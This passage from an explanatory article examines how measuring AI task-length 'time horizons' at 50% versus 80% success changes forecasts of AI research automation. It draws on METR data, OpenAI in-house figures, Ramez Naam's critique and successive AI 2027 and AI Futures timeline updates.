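| Month (2026) | Success, 2–4 h | Success, 4–8 h | Implied 50% horizon | Implied 80% horizon |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| March | 23% | 13% | 51 min | 13 min |
| October | 46% | 35% | 2 h 13 min | 16 min |

In seven months, the 50% horizon grew 2.6-fold, while the 80% horizon grew by only about 30%. The 80% figures are unreliable because they are far below the length of the shortest task in either band. But they show how much the choice of success rate can affect the apparent rate of improvement when the curve gets flatter, as it did for Opus 4.5.

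OpenAI cautions that the rise may partly reflect changes in what researchers delegate, not only a gain in ability. Its September report, *Research acceleration: The view inside OpenAI* (2026), also measured success indirectly. An AI agent judged whether each task had succeeded, and OpenAI left out the uncertain cases. More than half of the successful four-to-eight-hour tasks needed at least one human intervention.

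Success rates also varied by type of work. From August to mid-October, agents succeeded 79% of the time at monitoring training runs and 25% of the time at writing the code that runs models for users. A researcher who knows this can delegate monitoring with much more confidence than if they knew only the 46% average.

Despite the failures, OpenAI's researchers value the agents highly. In a survey of 101 people, the median respondent said they would give up 40% of their team's headcount for three months of access to them, The Rundown AI reports. The question was hypothetical, and the respondents work for the company that makes the agents. Still, their answers are hard to reconcile with the view that agents are of little use below a 95% success rate. They fit better with the low break-even rates in the four-hour example, since these researchers supervise their agents and can step in.

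### Naam's comparison with the benchmark

The futurist and novelist Ramez Naam draws a more skeptical conclusion from OpenAI's data. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (2026), he compared the 80% horizons that benchmarks imply with those seen inside OpenAI and Google. The benchmark horizon was 33 times as long as OpenAI's and 41 times as long as Google's. For the original AI 2027 scenario, the ratios were above 100.

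Naam estimated the benchmark horizons from the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), which combines a model's scores on many benchmarks into one number, rather than taking them directly from METR's chart. Naam converted ECI scores into METR-style horizons, then divided them by the 80% horizon in each company's data on real work. For the best AI available on September 1, the conversion gave 26.7 hours, which was 133 times OpenAI's in-house horizon (about 12 minutes) and 177 times Google's (about 9 minutes). The smaller ratios of 33 and 41 compare benchmark and in-house horizons for the same models. If they use the same in-house figures, they imply benchmark horizons of six to seven hours.

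Naam attributes the gap to benchmarks' use of tasks that a computer can score, which favors well-defined problems over messy ones. Kinniment and colleagues found models much weaker on METR's own judgment tasks, which supports this explanation.

Naam considers the objection that ECI may not be the ideal measure. The conversion does add error, and 26.7 hours is beyond the 16 hours at which METR considered its own suite unreliable. But the lower figure of six to seven hours would have to be wrong by a factor of 33 to close the gap with OpenAI, and a faulty conversion wouldn't change the 12-minute figure.

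Another objection is that some of the tasks researchers delegate are impossible. If an instruction is contradictory or an idea can't work, no agent will succeed, however short the task. Impossible tasks would lower the 80% horizon in particular, because they limit the success rate an agent can reach. They probably explain part of the gap. If 15% of the tasks in OpenAI's October data were impossible, the implied 80% horizon on the rest would be about 34 minutes instead of 16. If 30% were impossible, it would be 78 minutes. Even if half were, it would be about four and a half hours, still short of the benchmark figure.

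Perhaps Anthropic is far ahead of both companies. Naam's comparison uses little or no data from Anthropic, which Naam criticizes for not publishing figures as detailed as OpenAI's. The Rundown AI reports Anthropic's estimate that by August Claude was leading about a quarter of the company's AI research and development, up from less than 1% six months earlier. But "leading" means completing most of a task under human supervision, so the figure can't be converted into an 80% horizon.

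The two sides of Naam's comparison may also measure human time differently. METR's times come from people new to a project. Maintainers worked 5 to 18 times faster than METR's contractors, so if OpenAI's estimates refer to researchers who already know the code, that difference alone would shrink the 33-fold gap to about two- to seven-fold. A moderate share of impossible tasks could explain much of the rest.

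That would mean most of the error isn't in METR's measurements, but a research manager would still be wrong to read them as hours of staff time saved. The choice of 80% also matters, because with GPT-5's slope, a benchmark horizon of 6.6 hours at 80% corresponds to about 36 hours at 50%, 16 times the in-house estimate of 2 hours 13 minutes. For researchers who check their agents' work, the in-house estimate is probably a better guide to what they can delegate than Naam's 12 minutes.

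## How much the choice moves the forecasts

A forecaster who extrapolates the 80% horizon gets later dates than one who extrapolates the 50% horizon. If the two horizons double at the same rate, the delay is easy to calculate. When the 50% horizon reaches a target length, the 80% horizon is still shorter by the ratio t50/t80, and it has to keep doubling until it makes up the difference:

delay = doubling time × log2(t50/t80)

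GPT-5's 50% horizon is 5.5 times its 80% horizon, so the 80% horizon needs about 2.5 more doublings to reach the same length. That takes 17 months at METR's original doubling time of seven months, or 9 months at the recent doubling time of 3.6 months. The delay depends only on the ratio and the doubling time, so it is the same for day-long tasks as for year-long ones.

The rule extends to any success rate. The general formula in METR's *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results* (2026) puts the horizon at success rate p at h(1/p − 1)^(1/β), so the 80% horizon trails by 2/β doublings. With GPT-5's slope, the delays relative to the 50% horizon are:

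| Success rate | Extra doublings | Delay at 7 months per doubling | Delay at 3.6 months |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 2.5 | 17 months | 9 months |
| 90% | 3.9 | 27 months | 14 months |
| 99% | 8.1 | 57 months | 29 months |

GPT-5's 99% horizon is only 30 seconds, but at the recent pace of progress, using the 99% horizon instead of the 50% horizon would delay forecasts by about two and a half years, if the fitted curve holds at 99% reliability.

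### When the rule fails

The delay between the 50% and 80% horizons reaching a given task length changes if the ratio between them changes. Commenters on *METR Time Horizons*, a 2026 post about the faster trend, noticed that after o3 METR's 80% horizon seemed to return to an older, slower trend while the 50% horizon kept its pace. Starting from GPT-5's horizons, if the 50% horizon doubles every four months and the 80% horizon every five, they would reach one working month (167 hours) about 18 months apart, compared with 10 months if both double every four.

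Some of that drift is probably noise or a product of METR's fitting method, which Barry found to exaggerate the gap for recent models. But the ratio could become very large on some kinds of work. In Redwood Research's *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks*, Ryan Greenblatt expected that by the end of 2026, on software tasks that are easy to check and need few new ideas, 50% horizons would be years to decades and 90% horizons only hours or days. A 50% horizon of two working years and a 90% horizon of two working days would be eight doublings apart, twice as many as GPT-5's slope implies.

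If growth is superexponential, the delay from using the 80% horizon instead of the 50% horizon shrinks over time. If the first doubling takes 4.5 months and each later one takes 10% less time than the one before, a gap of 2.5 doublings delays the forecast by about 10 months at the start, but by less than four months after ten doublings. Forecasters who expect strongly superexponential growth therefore have less reason to care which horizon they extrapolate.

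### METR's forecast of month-long tasks

In 2025, Kwa and colleagues extrapolated their trend and predicted that AI would complete month-long tasks (167 hours of work) at 50% success between 2027 and 2031. Claude 3.7 Sonnet had a 50% horizon of 59 minutes in February 2025, which is 7.4 doublings short of 167 hours. At seven months per doubling, the 50% horizon would reach 167 hours in mid-2029, the middle of the predicted range. The model's 80% horizon was 15 minutes, so it would need two more doublings and reach 167 hours in August 2030.

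That 14-month delay is well inside METR's own four-year range. It's also smaller than the effect of the doubling time. At 3.6 months per doubling, the same starting points give May 2027 for the 50% horizon and December 2027 for the 80% horizon. The faster rate has been closer to the truth so far. By November 2026, seven-month doublings would have produced a 50% horizon of about eight hours, and 3.6-month doublings one of about 56 hours. METR's updated chart has the best models finishing tasks that take a person a working week. (Moss's typical 80% horizon trails by only three to five months, because *METR’s data can’t distinguish between trajectories* separates the spread of task difficulty from the slope.)

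The rule also fits Greenblatt's forecast from August 2025. In Redwood Research's *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)* (2025), Greenblatt assumed a doubling every 170 days, which put two-week tasks at 50% success around the start of 2028. One more doubling gives month-long tasks at 50% in mid-2028, and 2.5 more give month-long tasks at 80% in August 2029. Greenblatt estimated that this last milestone was "4 years away", which is also August 2029.

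Greenblatt didn't expect AI research to be automated when the 80% horizon reached one month. Greenblatt's median guess was that fully automating research engineering would take about two more years, even with AI speeding up the work. That is longer than the delay from using the 80% horizon instead of the 50% one.

### AI 2027 already used the 80% horizon

*AI 2027* is a scenario published in April 2025 by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group led by Daniel Kokotajlo. In it, an AI company automates its coding and then the rest of its research during 2027. One model in the scenario's timelines supplement, *Timelines Forecast* (Lifland and Jurkovic, 2025), extrapolated the 80% horizon, starting from Claude 3.7 Sonnet's 15 minutes. A second model, which Lifland trusted more, also required 80% success on its month-long coding tasks. The common accusation that the scenario relies on AI that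 fails half the time is therefore wrong. Naam's complaint that benchmark horizons far exceed those in real work still applies, whichever success rate is used.

The supplement forecasts a "superhuman coder", an AI that can do any coding task the company's best engineer can do. The company must be able to use 5% of its computing power to run 30 times as many copies as it has research engineers, each working 30 times as fast as the best engineer.

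Lifland reasoned that an AI with skills as even as a human team's would need a success rate somewhat below 50%, partly because METR bases its task lengths only on people who succeeded. The AI of the time had much less even skills, so it might have needed over 90%. Lifland expected the first superhuman coder to have more even skills than that and chose 80%, also because METR published figures for that level. The model left out uncertainty about the success rate, on the grounds that a change in it can be treated as a change in the required horizon.

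That required horizon was much less certain than the success rate. Lifland set it at 10 working years and Jurkovic at 1.5 months. If the model's initial doubling time of 4.5 months is held constant, that difference moves the forecast date by 28 months. Starting from Claude 3.7 Sonnet's 50% horizon instead of its 80% horizon, with the same requirement, would have made the date only nine months earlier. Lifland's 80% confidence interval for the required horizon ran from one month to 1,200 years, a range of about 14 doublings.

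The 10-year requirement already included a large allowance for the weaknesses of METR's benchmark. Lifland thought a six-month horizon would be enough on real tasks timed with the best engineers. He then raised it 20-fold, mainly because METR's tasks give clearer feedback than real work and METR's baseliners were slower than the best engineers. That increase equals 4.3 doublings, compared with the two doublings between Claude 3.7 Sonnet's 50% and 80% horizons.

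Corrections to the models had similarly large effects. A May 2025 update moved Lifland's median for the time-horizon model from August 2027 to February 2029. The biggest change, a better treatment of diminishing returns in software research, moved it by 13 months. In December, Lifland and Jurkovic disclosed a bug in the second model that had exaggerated how much AI would speed up research on the way to a superhuman coder. In their example, the speedup at the halfway point was 3.06 times instead of 1.87. Fixing the bug moved that model's median by about nine months.

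### How the 80% curve has held up

When METR reported an 80% horizon of 25 minutes for GPT-5 in August 2025, tdko called it strong evidence against AI 2027's superexponential curve. The curve on the project's graph reached four hours by the end of 2025, nearly ten times GPT-5's result. Lifland replied that the graph showed a simplified version of the model, but accepted that it was reasonable to judge the forecast by the graph. He argued that GPT-5 didn't strongly contradict the actual model's central path to a superhuman coder in March 2027. The 25-minute estimate was also imprecise, with a 95% interval of 8 to 65 minutes.

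The criticism of the graph was right. METR's time horizons for the year's last big releases were around half an hour, about an eighth of the curve's value.

The 80% horizon's growth matched the model itself more closely than the graphed curve. In *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) found that the horizon had grown at 1.04 times the pace of a central model path but 0.66 times the pace of the graphed curve, which they said contained an error. The central path came from simulations that reach a superhuman coder in March 2027, and the comparison adjusts for METR's revised task suite.

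The 1.04 figure is weak evidence for the most dramatic part of the forecast, superexponential growth. If the first doubling takes 4.5 months and each later one takes 10% less time than the one before, the horizon after ten months is only about 12% longer than it would be under steady exponential growth. METR's error bars are far wider than that, so ten months of data can't distinguish superexponential growth from exponential growth.

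Across all of AI 2027's quantitative predictions, Lifland and Kokotajlo put progress at about 65% of the scenario's pace. A critic at the blog Second Thoughts objected that this average relied mainly on benchmark scores and data center construction, while AI's speedup of software research had reached just 17% of the predicted level. An AI 2027 co-author replied that the leading labs' revenue had since exceeded the prediction. By August 2026, the project had raised its estimate of the overall pace to 70–90%.

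### The requirement and the shape of the trend

In December 2025, the project replaced its model from earlier that year. *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model* (2025) forecasts the Automated Coder, the point at which an AI company would rather lose its human software engineers than stop using AI for coding. With Lifland's settings, the new model put the older superhuman coder milestone up to five years later than the old one. The largest part of that delay, about two years, came from a lower estimate of how much AI would help before coding is fully automated.

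Slow growth in the 80% horizon accounted for 0.6 years of the shift. This is the clearest case of the choice of success rate affecting a published forecast, because the model used only 80% horizons, so Opus 4.5's record at 50% had no effect on it. Some of the 0.6 years may not have been justified, because Opus 4.5's 80% horizon probably rose by more than half when METR revised its tasks.

Kokotajlo was unsure what the target should be, asking "is a 1 month 80% horizon enough? Or do we need 100 years?" In April 2026, impressed by Claude Opus 4.6, Kokotajlo cut the 80% horizon required for an Automated Coder from three years to one. At Kokotajlo's new doubling time of four months, that change moves the forecast earlier by log2(3) × 4, or a little over six months. Switching from the 80% horizon to the 50% horizon would move it by about ten months, assuming GPT-5's ratio between the two.

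Kokotajlo's median for the Automated Coder moved further than that, from late 2029 to mid-2028. *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead, 2026) also cites METR's new task suite, results from newer models, and a shorter doubling time, which Kokotajlo lowered from 5.5 months to four. On a steady exponential trend, the shorter doubling time alone would cut about 18 months from the forecast over the 12 or so doublings between Opus 4.6's 80% horizon and three working years.

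The shape of the trend can matter more than any of these. The table shows when Opus 4.6's horizons from February 2026 (12 hours at 50% and 1 hour 10 minutes at 80%) would reach one working year of 2,000 hours. The first doubling takes four months in every row, and the calculation leaves out any speedup from AI doing research.

| Each doubling takes | 50% horizon reaches one year | 80% horizon reaches one year | Delay |
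|---|---|---|---|
| 10% less time than the last | November 2027 | May 2028 | 5.5 months |
| the same time | July 2028 | September 2029 | 13.5 months |
| 10% more time than the last | June 2029 | January 2032 | 30.5 months |

For the 80% horizon, the first and last rows are more than three and a half years apart. The AI Futures Model has a parameter for this, the "doubling difficulty growth factor", which sets how much easier or harder each doubling is than the one before. Kwa says in METR's *Time horizon limitations* (2026) that this parameter can move the Automated Coder milestone anywhere between 2028 and 2050. In Kokotajlo's version of the December model, assuming steady exponential growth delayed the milestone by five years, to 2034, but adding a four-month doubling time brought it back to 2030.

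The case for superexponential growth is mostly theoretical. It holds that if AI will eventually outperform people at tasks of every length, its horizon must at some point become infinite. Lifland and Jurkovic noted a problem with this argument in their 2025 supplement. METR scores AI on its absolute success rate, so the horizon stays finite as long as that rate keeps falling with task length, as it does for people. A very capable AI might therefore have an extremely long but finite horizon.

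Doublings have become faster since 2024, but Kokotajlo suspected in December 2025 that the cause was a rapid increase in reinforcement learning (training by trial and error) that companies couldn't sustain. In the same year, Greenblatt gave a 10–15% chance that superexponential growth would make doublings at least twice as fast, on average, before the 80% horizon reached a month. Greenblatt reported that Kokotajlo's figure was about 35%.

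### Forecasts without a time horizon

This sensitivity led Kwa to build a forecast that doesn't use time horizons. The model in METR's *A simpler AI timelines model predicts 99% AI R&D automation in ~2032* (2026) has eight parameters, versus 33 in the AI Futures Model. It assumes that AI could already do between a quarter and a half of AI research tasks in January 2026, and that this share rises along a logistic curve as computing power and software improve. Its median date for 99% automation is in 2032. The result depends mainly on how quickly better AI leads to more automation and how fast software research reaches diminishing returns. The model doesn't use a success rate, but someone still has to judge what counts as an automated task.

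The AI Futures Project reduced its reliance on time horizons in August 2026. *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026) gives two reasons: nobody knows what horizon corresponds to an Automated Coder, or whether any finite horizon does, and people disagree strongly about how superexponential the trend will be. The update adds two other ways to estimate when an Automated Coder will arrive. One is based on AI companies' revenue, and the other on coding uplift, which is how many times faster AI makes the companies' software engineers.

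They prefer coding uplift, partly because they have a clearer idea of how large it would be at the milestone. A simple version of the method assumes that the gain (uplift minus one) grows exponentially. Kokotajlo put the current uplift at 2, the doubling time of the gain at five months, and the uplift of an Automated Coder at 20. The gain must therefore rise from 1 to 19, which takes 4.25 doublings, or 21 months. This puts the forecast for an Automated Coder at May 2028.

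Uplift is also hard to measure. An Anthropic staff survey in April 2026 gave an average of 4, while a METR study found 1.04 to 1.2, which METR thought was too low because developers who expected AI to help were less likely to take part. Replacing Kokotajlo's starting uplift with 1.2 and keeping his other two numbers moves the date a year later, to May 2029. Uncertainty about today's uplift therefore affects the forecast at least as much as the choice between the 50% and 80% horizons does at the recent pace.

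The revenue method relates the leading AI developer's revenue to its models' scores on the Epoch Capabilities Index. Revenue has grown about tenfold for every 15-point gain in score. The forecasters then guess how much revenue a company would have when it develops an Automated Coder.

Time horizons, uplift and revenue gave similar dates under Kokotajlo's settings. This is mildly reassuring, but Kokotajlo chose the inputs to all three, and *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* acknowledges that the forecasters may have unconsciously favored values that confirmed their existing views. The forecasters' overall medians for the Automated Coder still differed, with Kokotajlo's at November 2027, Halstead's at January 2029 and Lifland's at January 2030.

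In November, the project predicted that a Superhuman AI Researcher would probably arrive in 2027. A company would rather rely entirely on such AIs than have the world's best human researchers without AI. *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) cites as the main evidence a METR estimate that Anthropic was making AI progress about twice as fast as its historical rate. METR guessed that AI caused perhaps 80% of the acceleration, so the forecasters inferred that AI was speeding up progress 1.7-fold. In August, even Kokotajlo's version of the model had given less than a 4% chance of a speedup that large by November.

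They then ran several simple extrapolations. One projected AI's research taste, its skill at choosing and interpreting experiments, and gave July or September 2027. Another projected the share of research tasks Anthropic had automated and gave late 2027. A third used the speedups staff reported and gave mid-2028. When the forecasters kept only the runs of the AI Futures Model that matched the 1.7-fold speedup, the median was February 2027.

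None of the simple extrapolations uses a time horizon, so switching between 50% and 80% wouldn't change them. The forecast is much more sensitive to METR's estimate of Anthropic's progress. METR said it wouldn't be surprised by anything from 1.3 to 3 times the historical rate. At 1.3 times, if AI still accounted for 80% of the acceleration, AI would be speeding up progress by a factor of only about 1.2, and most of the reason for moving the forecast to 2027 would disappear.
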